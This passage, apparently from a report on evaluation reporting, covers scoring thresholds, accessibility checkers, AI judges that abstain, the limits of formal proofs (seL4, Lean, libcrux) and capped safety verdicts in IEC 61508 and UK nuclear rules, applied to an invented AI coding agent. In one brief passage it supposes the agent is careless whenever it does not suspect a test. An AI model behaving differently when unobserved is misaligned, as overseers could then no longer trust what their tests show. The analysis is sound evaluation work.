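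In practice the threshold is often a little higher because, in many categories, a correct answer earns points only if a separate program confirms the evidence the verifier supplies with it. If the program confirms the evidence for 80 percent of correct answers, the threshold rises to about 95.2 percent confidence.

By the same arithmetic, "safe" is far from justified in the agent case. Assume for illustration that the six checked criteria hold and that each of the four unchecked ones independently has a 95 percent chance of holding. The probability that all four hold is only 81 percent. Under SV-COMP's points for "true", answering "safe" would lose more than four points on average, so the tool should answer "unknown". Answering "safe" would be worthwhile only if each of the four had at least a 98.5 percent chance of holding.

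The 94.1 percent threshold comes from the contest's scoring, and there is no particular reason to use it for safety. In general, the threshold is the penalty for a wrong answer divided by the sum of that penalty and the reward for a correct one. A company that considers a false "safe" 99 times as bad as a correct "safe" is good should require 99 percent confidence. SV-COMP also prevents tools from winning by always abstaining. A verifier that always answers "unknown" scores zero, which places it ahead of any competitor with a negative score, but only tools with a positive score can win a medal.

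"Unknown" alone is too coarse for a report. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* uses it for crashes, time-outs and running out of memory as well as for problems the tool cannot decide. The contest doesn't need to separate these because they all score zero. A company reading a report does need them separated, because running the tool for longer may resolve a time-out but would not help with criterion 9.

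### Web accessibility

Automated evaluators are widely used to check web accessibility. W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) contain criteria for making websites usable by people with disabilities. One criterion requires text alternatives for images, so that software can read the text aloud to blind users. A program can detect that an image has no alternative text, but if the text is "photo", someone usually has to look at the image to judge whether that is good enough. W3C describes one technique, for images used as submit buttons, as only a partial test of this criterion.

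Estimates of how much automated tools find vary with what people count. *Benchmarking Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools* (Vigo, Brown and Conway, 2013) compared six tools with expert judgments. The tools covered at most half of the WCAG criteria and found between 14 and 38 percent of the violations. Some of the tools that found more violations also raised more false alarms. In 2017 the UK's Government Digital Service built a page with more than 140 deliberate accessibility barriers. The best tool found about 40 percent of them, and nearly 30 percent were not found by any tool.

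In 2021 Deque, a company that sells accessibility testing tools, analysed nearly 300,000 issues from audits of its customers' websites and reported a higher figure, with automated tests finding 57 percent of them. Deque counted every occurrence of a problem, and a few easily detected problems occur very often. Insufficient contrast between text and background alone made up about 30 percent of the issues. The British page contained many different planted barriers, so it gave common problems much less weight. Deque's figure is probably the better guide to the share of defects a tool will find on ordinary sites, though Deque has a commercial interest in a high number. The share of criteria covered is more relevant to a claim of conformity, because a site must meet every criterion at the level it claims.

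None of these figures is the probability that a site with a clean scan is accessible. Suppose a site has 100 defects and a tool finds 57. If the developers fix those 57 and run the tool again, it reports no defects, but 43 remain.

When W3C compares automated tools with its test rules, it allows them to report "cannot tell". Each rule comes with examples that should pass, fail or be inapplicable. A tool's check contradicts the rule if it passes an example that should fail, or fails one that should not, but a "cannot tell" result does not count as a contradiction. To be fully consistent with the rule, the check must also fail at least one of the examples that should fail and leave no example untested. A tool can therefore leave hard cases undecided, but it does not qualify as fully consistent if it never reports a failure.

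The company accessiBe made a much stronger claim for its widget, a piece of code that website owners add to their pages, which used AI to adjust the pages for users with disabilities. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that accessiBe had made false or unsupported claims that the widget could make any website compliant with WCAG, and had presented paid reviews as independent opinions. In January 2025 the FTC announced a settlement under which accessiBe would pay $1 million, and it made the order final in April. The order bars the company from claiming that its automated products can make any website WCAG-compliant, or keep it so, unless it has evidence. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

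The widget was meant to repair websites as well as test them, but the claim had the same form as the verdict in the agent case. "Compliant with WCAG" is a conclusion about every criterion at the chosen level, including those that no program can check. A claim such as "the tool found no failures of the criteria it tests, and a person must review the following" would have been easier to support, but it would have made the widget harder to sell to an owner who wanted to avoid paying for that review.

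### AI graders

Evaluators often give a model judge a rubric, a list of criteria to apply to each output. Large rubric benchmarks from 2025 do not let the judge abstain. In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for replies to medical questions, and the judge marks each one met or not met. The judge in OpenAI's PaperBench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce research papers, also grades each individual requirement as met or not.

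A forced choice can err in either direction. Some HealthBench criteria add points for good content and others deduct them for bad content. Suppose the company used a rubric like this for its agent, and part of a log was missing. One criterion gives points if the agent asked for permission before changing a live database, and another deducts them if it made the change without permission. The judge finds no evidence for either and marks both "not met", so the agent gets no points for asking but also avoids the deduction.

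In *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, advises evaluators to let a model judge give a third answer, "Unknown", when it lacks information. This reduces invented grades but brings back the denominator problem. Suppose a judge rates 270 of the company's 300 runs harmless and 6 harmful, and cannot tell for 24. The share of harmless runs is 97.8 percent if the evaluator leaves out the 24, 90 percent if it counts them as harmful, and between 90 and 98 percent if they remain unresolved. Leaving them out is risky because judges may abstain most often on long, complicated runs, where harm may also be more common.

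Abstention can make the remaining grades more reliable. In *Trust or Escalate* (2025), Jung, Brahman and Choi had model judges choose the better of two chatbot replies and abstain when their estimated confidence was below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using examples people had already labelled. On a set of comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80 percent agreement with people, their method guaranteed more than 80 percent agreement while grading almost 80 percent of the comparisons. The improvement applies only to the comparisons the judges graded, and choosing between chatbot replies is a different task from detecting harm.

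A judge will use the third answer well only if its developers reward it for doing so. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks teach models to guess, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t*, awarding one point for a correct answer and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one. With *t* set at 16/17, a wrong answer loses 16 times as many points as a correct one earns, the same ratio as in SV-COMP.

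The company could use this rule to choose between two judges by testing them on 100 runs that its engineers have already labelled. Suppose the first judge grades every run and gets 95 right and 5 wrong. The second grades 80 runs, gets 79 right and 1 wrong, and returns "cannot tell" for the other 20. The first judge has the higher share of correct grades, 95 percent to 79 percent. If each correct grade earns 1 point and each error loses 16, the second judge scores higher, 63 points to 15, although the engineers would have to read the 20 ungraded runs themselves.

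## How do formal verification projects report what was not proved?

A formal proof has an exact statement, so a project that relies on one can describe what it has established more precisely than most evaluators can. The verification boundary separates what was proved from everything else the project depends on, but the label "formally verified" does not show where that boundary is. Hülsing and Oliveira (2024) point out in *Formally-Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the term is very broad and changes meaning with context.

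### What lies outside a proof

The proof for criterion 1 of the agent case shows that a model of the permission filter satisfies a specification, the formal statement that no write lands outside the project folder. The specification may still differ from what the company wants. For example, it might cover writing to files but not renaming them.

The company also trusts some tools, such as the proof checker and the compiler that turns the filter's source code into a running program. Finally, the proof does not cover the operating system, the hardware, or any code that passes requests to the filter. A fault in any of these could let the agent write where it should not, even if the proof is valid.

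### seL4's list of assumptions

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the central program that controls memory and decides what other programs may do. Its developers proved that its C code implements a formal specification, and they publish a list of what they took for granted. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the kernel contains about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors, which the proof assumes are correct. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it runs within its operating conditions. It leaves out the management of caches and of the table that the processor uses to look up memory addresses.

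The entry on assembly code gives the amount of code and its main purpose, which is to enter and leave the kernel and to access the hardware. This detail lets a reader estimate how much work it would take to review. The seL4 FAQ adds that people have thoroughly reviewed these low-level parts by hand, and that the developers made the assumptions because a research project has limited resources. In principle, further proofs could remove all of these assumptions.

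A separate seL4 file lists the configurations that the proof covers. On 64-bit Intel-type processors, the proof covers the kernel only without VT-x and VT-d, two hardware features that support virtual machines. According to the same file, the proof doesn't cover the compiler or linker, but additional tools can close this gap on 32-bit ARM and RISC-V processors. Whether the proofs go "down to the binary code", as another seL4 page claims, therefore depends on the processor.

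One of the hardware assumptions later failed. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, recounts that researchers proved that information in seL4 flows only where the security policy permits. Five years later, the discovery of Spectre, a processor flaw that can leak secrets, showed that real systems could violate this property. The theorem still held for the model, which did not match how real processors behave. Users could learn from the published list that the guarantee depended on the hardware, though not that Spectre would break it.

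### Axiom reports in Lean

Lean can produce part of such a list automatically. A user who has not finished a proof can write `sorry` in place of a missing step, and Lean will accept the theorem with a warning. Other theorems can then build on it. In this example, the first theorem has no proof and the second one uses it:

```
theorem step (n : Nat) : n * n + n = n * (n + 1) := by sorry
theorem result : 5 * 5 + 5 = 5 * (5 + 1) := step 5
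#print axioms result
-- 'result' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

According to the Lean reference manual, Lean shows the blue double check marks that indicate a finished proof even when a theorem depends on an incomplete proof. The command `#print axioms` traces all of a theorem's dependencies and reports `sorryAx`, an axiom that can prove anything, if any of them is incomplete.

A finished Lean proof should normally list at most three axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third concerns grouping equivalent objects together. The Lean documentation also describes axioms whose purpose is not mathematical, which appear when a proof relies on the result of running compiled code. The reader of such a proof has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

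Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, argues that a serious checking tool should not rely on the command, because it is part of the user interface and could have bugs. An independent checker can reduce this dependence. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one that can recheck all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original checker.

A clean axiom report also omits any assumption written into the theorem. For example, the assumption about file paths is part of the permission filter theorem, not an axiom, so the company would see only standard axioms in the report.

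People therefore have to describe these assumptions separately. A review by the Ethereum Foundation does this for a Lean verification of SP1, software that produces proofs that a program ran correctly. It separates standard assumptions, such as the correctness of Lean's kernel, from nonstandard ones, such as the correctness of the part that connects SP1's components. Almost every Lean project makes the standard assumptions, so the separation shows readers which assumptions may need a closer look. The reviewers also correct the developers' announcement of "correctness" for certain instructions, because the developers had proved only soundness, a narrower property.

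### Conditional model checking

A proof attempt can also stop before it covers every case. A model checker, which systematically explores the states a program can reach, may run out of time or memory on a large program. It then usually reports "unknown", as the verifiers in SV-COMP do, and discards everything it had already established.

In 2012, Dirk Beyer, Thomas Henzinger, Erkan Keremoglu and Philipp Wendler proposed conditional model checking to preserve that work. Their checker outputs a condition Ψ, and the program meets its specification as long as its execution stays within Ψ. If the checker finishes and finds no error, Ψ is "true". If it has to stop early, Ψ describes the part it has covered.

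Suppose a program receives a whole number *n*, zero or greater, and writes to a table with 100 places, numbered 0 to 99:

```
if n < 100:
    k = n
else:
    k = scramble(n)
table[k] = 1
```

The specification is that the program never writes outside the table. The checker handles the first branch, where *k* equals *n* and must be below 100. It then runs out of memory while analyzing `scramble`, a long calculation. An ordinary checker would report "unknown", while a conditional one would report that the specification holds if *n* < 100.

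The developers could then show that the rest of their software never supplies a number of 100 or more. Or they could pass the condition to another tool, which would only need to check the remaining inputs. If that tool proves the specification for *n* ≥ 100, the two results together cover every input.

A correct condition can still be nearly useless. "The specification holds if *n* = 0" is also true of this program. A checker that has proved nothing can correctly output the condition "false", which no execution satisfies. A reader needs to know how often the condition holds in real use, which the checker cannot determine from the code alone.

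### Testing verified systems

Researchers have tested verified systems to see where they fail. In 2011, Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr published a study in which they tested C compilers with Csmith, their tool for generating random C programs whose results the language standard fully determines. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran each version and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so the researchers didn't need to know the correct output in advance.

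Over three years, researchers used Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, to test 11 compilers and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its central stages preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith found errors in CompCert's front end, which was unverified at the time. It also exposed a gap in the formal model of PowerPC processors. The model did not limit a number that has to fit into 16 bits, so CompCert generated invalid instructions, which the assembler rejected. But after about six years of processor time, the researchers had not found in CompCert's verified central stages the kind of errors they had found in every other compiler. This is strong evidence that the proof helped prevent such errors.

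However, *SoK* describes later work by Kang and colleagues, who found a bug in a verified analysis inside CompCert and another in a verified helper function. An incomplete specification had hidden one bug, and an invalid axiom had hidden the other.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang, Xi Wang and Arvind Krishnamurthy examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems whose developers had proved properties of how the systems' computers cooperate over a network. By reading and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the proved code to the network and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools, where a fault can make an unproved program appear verified. In one case, the proof assumed that the network never duplicates messages, but the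 real network could duplicate them.

The researchers then built a toolkit to test the interface between the proved and unproved code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A list of assumptions can similarly show users where testing is most likely to find bugs.

### The libcrux dispute

A dispute in 2026 concerned both the location of a boundary and how a company had described it. Cryspen, a company that makes verification tools, developed libcrux, a cryptographic library in the programming language Rust. The library includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, standard methods for agreeing on secret keys and for signing messages that are meant to withstand quantum computers. (As Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) explains, the company moved its cryptographic engineering into a spin-off called CE Labs in June, so some texts use that name.)

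Cryspen had made broad claims for the library. In an earlier README, a project's introductory file, it called libcrux "the formally verified crypto library". A 2024 package description, in Lib.rs' *ML-KEM*, states without qualification that the ML-KEM code "is formally verified using hax and F*". Hax is Cryspen's tool for translating Rust into F*, a programming language with proof tools. A later description, in Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), lists the verified parts, which include serialization (converting data to and from bytes) and the general code for the high-level algorithms.

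In the README, Cryspen explained that a "verified" badge meant that "most (or all)" of a package's default code was verified. It warned that some top-level functions might not be, and referred readers to more detailed notes for each package. A careful reader could therefore learn that verification did not cover the whole library, but not from the title. Cryspen's *libcrux 0.0.3* has the tagline "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library". Below it, Cryspen explains that compiled programs are not verified to resist side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from effects such as timing.

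In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that the library's ML-DSA code produced different keys from the same input on two computers. GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) attributes this to an unverified fallback for processors that lack a certain instruction. The fallback corrupted hashes, causing wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. Nadim Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, criticised Cryspen for fixing the bug without announcing it. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), the only security advisory came from a third party.

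That post, published on 5 February, also reported new bugs in unverified code. One was in hpke-rs, a separate Cryspen library for encrypting messages. Its message counter would return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, and hpke-rs would then reuse numbers that must never repeat, which could let an attacker read messages. Another bug was in libcrux itself. When a verified decryption routine received a malformed message, it correctly returned an error, but the unverified code around it then crashed.

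#### Cryspen's reply

Cryspen's chief research scientist replied on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He writes that verified libraries can still have bugs, which he has repeatedly seen in unverified components. He gives figures for HACL*, an older library whose code libcrux also uses. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of verified F*, and added 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code. In nine years they twice found errors in the specifications, but more commonly users found bugs in the supporting code.

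Bhargavan also lists what libcrux users must trust: F*, hax, the Rust compiler, system libraries and all the unverified code. He adds that the library is still in pre-release, and that Cryspen tests it on only a few mainstream platforms and has begun to revise its documentation. This is close to a usable boundary statement. But he also writes that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far, and that he would be very interested to hear of any.

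The two sides also disagreed about conduct. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account on GitHub, where the code is developed, closed its proposed fixes, and later merged them under the chief executive's name. Bhargavan does not mention the blocking but asks reviewers to work constructively and be patient. Cryspen's advisory of the same day, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the problems it fixed.

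#### Errors inside the boundary

Symbolic Software responded to Bhargavan by pointing to three errors in the formal texts for ML-KEM, which it describes in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). A week later, it reported another for ML-DSA in an update to *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026).

| Part | What the formal text stated | What it should have stated |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM decompression | Add 1,664, then divide by 2^*d* | Add 2^(*d*−1), then divide by 2^*d* |
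| ML-KEM encryption | Add polynomials written in two different forms | Convert them to the same form first |
| ML-KEM deserialization | Each 12-bit value fits in 1 bit | Each value fits in 12 bits |
| ML-DSA multiplication | Multiply *x* by *x* | Multiply *x* by *y* |

The decompression error is easy to follow. To round to the nearest whole number, one adds half the divisor before dividing. The author of the specification instead used 1,664, the right number for a neighbouring function with a different divisor. With *d* = 1, the specification turns 0 into 832, when the result should be 0. (Symbolic Software says that the specification is wrong for every input at the values of *d* that ML-KEM uses. This goes slightly too far, since with *d* = 11 both formulas turn 0 into 0.)

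The Rust code was correct in these places, so a completed proof attempt should have exposed the mismatch. F* did not report it because the developers had set it to admit the relevant modules, which means accepting their proofs without checking them. The serialization module was on a list of slow modules that the build settings admitted by default. Symbolic Software searched the project and found no automated run that turned checking on. The project's status table still had "yes" for this module in every column, including correctness, but a comment in the module's file gave its status as "Lax", a weaker level of checking.

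The multiplication error had a different cause. The developers had hidden the faulty definition from the solver and given it unproved statements about multiplication instead. These statements were correct but contradicted the definition, so running every proof would not have revealed the error. Symbolic Software argues that proofs built on this contradiction would accept incorrect code. That is possible in principle, because anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions, but the contradiction does not show that any particular proof reached a false conclusion.

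In the final version of *Verification Theatre* (2026), a paper on libcrux and hpke-rs, Kobeissi counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The four errors in specifications and proofs did not make the software compute wrong results, so "vulnerability" is a strong word for them. They also leave Bhargavan's claim intact in a narrow sense, because none is a bug in Rust code that a completed proof had covered. But the claim would have reassured readers mainly because they believed the proofs were complete and checked against the right specification, which was not true of the ML-KEM parts.

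Bhargavan also wrote that all the code must be reverified before any proposed change is merged, but if Symbolic Software is right about the build settings, the automatic runs could succeed without checking the admitted modules. The developers could have avoided the conflicting status reports by generating the table from the build and marking every admitted proof, as Lean's `#print axioms` command does by listing `sorryAx`.

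Kobeissi later extended this criticism to hax, the tool that translates Rust source code into F*. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies three classes of mismatch between the Rust code and its translation. In such cases, a proof about the F* version may not apply to the original code.

#### Amazon's boundary statements

*Verification Theatre* compares libcrux with verified cryptography from Amazon Web Services. Kobeissi finds the same types of failure in both projects but says they differ significantly in how they document the boundary, run their proofs and communicate their scope.

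The developers of s2n-bignum, a library of arithmetic routines that Amazon uses, publish a table of eleven risks with the main mitigation for each. They print planned mitigations in italics to distinguish them from existing ones. One risk is that the formal model of the processor is wrong, so they run random instructions in the model and on real hardware and compare the results. Every automated run does this for 30 minutes on eight processor cores. The developers also acknowledge that the test cannot cover every possible combination.

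Their proofs concern the exact bytes of the machine code, so users do not have to trust a compiler or assembler. But if another project reassembles the source, nothing automatically confirms that the bytes are the same. The developers of mlkem-native, an implementation of ML-KEM that builds on the same methods, have seen some assemblers produce different code.

The mlkem-native developers also state that they have no machine-checked proof that their C code computes the right answers. They have proved that it avoids faults such as reading outside its memory, and they rely on tests to check that its answers are right. Someone comparing only the labels would probably conclude that libcrux offered much stronger assurance for ML-KEM, because Cryspen had described even its high-level code as formally verified.

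### Computer-checked AI proofs in mathematics

Mathematical proofs do not depend on compilers or networks in the same way, but someone still has to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. As Live Science reported that month, the proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. This solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions with a prize of $1 million each.

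The checker established that this theorem follows from the axioms. People had to decide whether it answers the prize question by comparing it with the official description by the mathematician Charles Fefferman. Under that description, a solver can prove either that smooth solutions always exist without an outside force, or that solutions can break down, with a force allowed. The force must meet certain restrictions, such as being smooth. A checker would also accept a valid proof of a theorem that lacked these restrictions, even though that theorem would answer an easier question.

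Many mathematicians also wanted to know whether a breakdown can happen without a force. The September theorem did not settle this, so it supports the claim "OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes prize problem" but not "OpenAI proved that fluid equations break down on their own". On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that unforced breakdowns can happen, produced with a great deal of help from AI.

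OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, released on 26 October, required more judgment of this kind. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a full mathematical definition. The proof shows that the pure form of the theory is well defined in four dimensions. But a checker can only confirm that an object has the properties written down, so someone has to decide which properties make it the theory that physicists mean. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The proof solves half of the prize problem. The other half, which concerns a property called the mass gap, was still open late that month.

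Proof checkers also cannot determine who deserves credit, because the proof file would be the same no matter who had the idea first. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In the Yang–Mills case, the expert committee (Douglas, Gross and colleagues) accepted the proof but wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it depends on. Drafts, messages and dates could help settle such disputes.

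### A boundary statement for criterion 1

A boundary statement should identify what the theorem covers, which version of the software it concerns and what could make it irrelevant. Its entries need to be specific enough to test, like seL4's 340 lines of assembly code. It also needs to name someone who has compared the formal specification with the intended one, and give an expiry condition, because changes to the code can invalidate a proof.

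For criterion 1, the company might write the following. The details are invented, like the rest of the agent case.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Theorem | In the formal model, the filter refuses every request to create, change, rename or delete a file whose path is outside the project folder. |
| Assumption in the theorem | Every path inside the project folder leads to a file inside it. |
| Software covered | Version 2.3 of the filter, identified by its hash. The proof concerns a model of the filter written in Lean, not the compiled program. |
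| Evidence that the model fits | The model and the compiled filter gave the same answer to 100,000 random requests. This does not prove that they always agree. |
| Proof status | Lean's kernel and an independent checker accepted the full proof. It uses only the three standard axioms and has no missing steps. |
| Trusted without proof | The proof checkers, the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. |
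| Not covered | Damage to files inside the folder, reading of secrets, calls to outside services, and any write that does not pass through the filter. |
| Human judgment | The chief engineer compared the theorem with the written security requirement on 1 December 2026 and found that they match. |
| Expiry | The statement lapses if the filter, the operating system or the way the agent accesses files changes. |

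With this statement, a reader could question the assumption about paths. A program can scan the project folder for symbolic links that lead outside it, but a clean scan before the agent starts is not enough, because the agent is allowed to write inside the folder and could create such a link itself. The company would have to block the creation of links, or have the filter check where each path really leads before every write, and then prove the theorem again without the assumption.

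## When should an unchecked criterion cap the verdict?

The boundary statement describes what the proof for criterion 1 does not cover, but the company still has to decide whether the agent may work unattended. Capping the verdict settles part of that decision in advance.

An unchecked criterion should cap the verdict at the highest grade that could still be true if the criterion were false. Suppose criterion 8 is false, and the agent is careless whenever it does not suspect a test. "Safe unattended" would then be false, but "safe under supervision" could still be true, because a person would see each command before it ran. If a criterion's failure would not rule out any grade, it needs no cap.

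### Four capping rules

Standards and regulators use several versions of this idea, which give different results for the agent case.

| Rule | How it works | Result for the agent case |
|---|---|---|
| All must pass | The system passes only if every criterion passes. | No pass |
| Lowest component | Each part gets a grade, and the system gets the lowest of them. | "Safe under supervision", if unchecked criteria get that grade |
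| Fixed ceiling | No system of a certain kind can claim more than a set level. | "Safe under supervision", if the company allows no coding agent a higher grade |
| Worst value | The evaluator assumes the worst possible answer for anything unknown. | "Unsafe", because criteria 7 to 10 count as false |

Assuming the worst about an unchecked yes-or-no criterion is too harsh, because readers of the report can't tell an untested agent from one that failed. This assumption works better for quantities. If restoring a backup takes between one and four hours, the company can plan for four and still reach a useful conclusion.

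### Common Criteria: every part must pass

Security evaluators apply the first rule under Common Criteria, an international standard for testing computer products. Its evaluation manual, *CEM:2022*, allows a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. Every verdict is inconclusive until the evaluator assigns a pass or a fail, and the overall verdict is a pass only if every verdict beneath it is a pass.

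Under Common Criteria, each criterion starts as inconclusive, so an evaluator who forgot criterion 9 could not issue an overall pass. TTCN-3's starting value, "none", does not protect against forgotten criteria in this way.

The rules for network devices such as routers are stricter. According to ND iTC, the technical community that maintains them, the overall verdict is a fail unless the evaluator successfully completes every required activity. In rare cases an activity may be changed or dropped, but the certification body must agree and the evaluation report must document it. Because an incomplete evaluation fails, a manufacturer gains nothing by withholding evidence. However, a "fail" can mean either that the device is insecure or that the evaluator could not finish testing it, so readers need the reason as well as the verdict.

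An all-must-pass rule also covers only the listed requirements. If the company's list of harms omits the deletion of cloud backups, there will be no verdict on that harm, not even an inconclusive one. The company therefore has to add "the list of harms is complete" as a separate criterion, as it did with criterion 9.

### IEC 61508: the lowest component sets the level

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a system that rarely has to act, SIL 1 corresponds to a probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 that it fails when needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 corresponds to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

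A system has to meet the requirements for its hardware, its software and its protection against systematic mistakes in design and use. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, call this the weakest link principle. In their example, the hardware and the protection against systematic mistakes reach SIL 2 but the software reaches only SIL 1, so the system qualifies only for SIL 1.

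The same principle applies within the hardware. Engineers calculate the probability that it will fail, but the standard also caps the level based on the hardware's design. If the calculation indicates SIL 3 but the design allows only SIL 2, the hardware gets SIL 2.

The limit depends on how many dangerous failures the hardware can tolerate and on its safe failure fraction. This is the share of all failures that either are safe, such as a false alarm that shuts the plant down, or are dangerous but caught by the system's own diagnostics. For components whose behaviour under faults is not fully known, which usually includes those running application software, the limits are:

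| Safe failure fraction | Tolerates no dangerous failure | Tolerates one | Tolerates two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | No claim | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

A designer can claim only SIL 1 for a single sensor of this type with a safe failure fraction of 85 percent. To claim SIL 2, the designer could install two sensors, either of which can trigger the shutdown.

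Even when a system's calculated reliability is good enough, the cap limits how much a designer can gain from a number that omits important causes of failure. Lundteigen and Rausand (2006), in *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements*, note that the calculation includes only random hardware failures and usually leaves out software. They add that engineers may have overlooked some ways the system can fail and that the failure data are uncertain.

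The cap has a weakness of its own, because a designer can raise the safe failure fraction by adding safe failures, as Lundteigen and Rausand point out. Suppose that, per million hours, a component has 30 safe failures, 20 dangerous ones that its diagnostics detect and 50 dangerous ones that they miss. The fraction is 50 out of 100, or 50 percent, which is too low for any claim without redundancy. If a design change adds 50 false alarms, the fraction rises to 100 out of 150, or 67 percent, and the component qualifies for SIL 1 even though it still has the same 50 undetected dangerous failures. According to O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, that edition stressed that only failures that force the system into a safe state count as safe, which still includes false alarms that shut the plant down.

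#### Raising the limit

Designers can raise some of these limits by combining components. Microchip's *Rationale*, documentation from a chip manufacturer, explains that for systematic mistakes, two sufficiently independent elements that each qualify for one level can together claim the next level up. Designers may do this only once, so they can't reach the top level by combining many weak components. If the company had a second AI model approve the agent's commands, similar reasoning might justify a higher grade, but only if the two models did not tend to make the same mistakes, which is unlikely with two copies of one model.

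The 2010 edition also added a route that does not depend on the safe failure fraction. To use it, designers need minimum redundancy and adequate failure data from real use. They must also state how confident they are in the calculated failure probability, as Lundteigen and Rausand explain. exida's *Criteria for the Application of IEC 61508:2010 Route 2H* recommends this route because it gives a realistic level and does not impose "artificial redundancy". exida offers failure-rate databases for this purpose, so it has an interest in the route, but its objection to artificial redundancy is reasonable. If years of field data show that a valve is reliable, a rule written for poorly understood components is less useful. A draft of the standard's next edition, iTeh Standards' *prEN IEC 61508-2:2025* (2025), keeps constraints on hardware design.

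### The British limit for nuclear software

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets a fixed limit on reliability claims. According to its *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the lowest failure probability anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system is 1 in 10,000 each time the system has to act. Without a sufficiently robust justification, the limit is about 3 in 10.

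Between these two figures, the limit depends on the importance of the system and the evidence for it:

| Safety class | Initially acceptable claim | Limit if the system meets the relevant criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

To justify a claim, an operator must show that the developers worked to a high standard and that an independent team has searched the finished system for faults. Statistical testing can add support. ONR says that 99 percent confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000 tests without a failure, and the tests must represent real demands. ONR doesn't rule out stronger claims if software engineering improves.

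Under the guide, inspectors should assume the worst case for hidden faults, treating a fault as present until the next test that would reveal it. They should also reject any claim that a system detects 100 percent of its own faults.

#### Sizewell B

The protection software for England's Sizewell B reactor was a test case for this kind of reasoning in the early 1990s. The reactor has a computer-based primary protection system and a simpler secondary one built from hardware. According to UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*, a minister told Parliament in October 1991 that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to operating the primary system's software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case.

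*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that the primary system was originally required to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be sufficient, partly because the operator could make a stronger claim for the secondary system. The regulators accepted the primary system at the weaker figure, and later tests under representative conditions supported that figure with high confidence.

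ONR gives typical failure probabilities of 1 in 1,000 demands for the primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary one, which multiply to 1 in 10 million. The multiplication is valid only if the systems fail independently. If a single cause disabled both on 1 in 100,000 demands, the combined figure could not be better than that, however reliable each system was otherwise. ONR considers it an open question how to demonstrate such independence for two complex computer systems, so for the highest requirements it currently expects the secondary system to be simple hardware.

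Within each system, too, shared causes set the limit. According to *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992), the figures assigned to shared-cause failures limited the reliability that the operator claimed, not the calculated rates of random failure.

The reactor could operate despite the lower claim because the safety argument relied more on another system. The company could likewise rely less on the agent's own behaviour and more on a person who approves its commands.

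### The worst case consistent with a stated belief

During the Sizewell discussions, some people seemed to reason informally that if they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues worked out how confident someone would have to be in the first figure to justify this reasoning.

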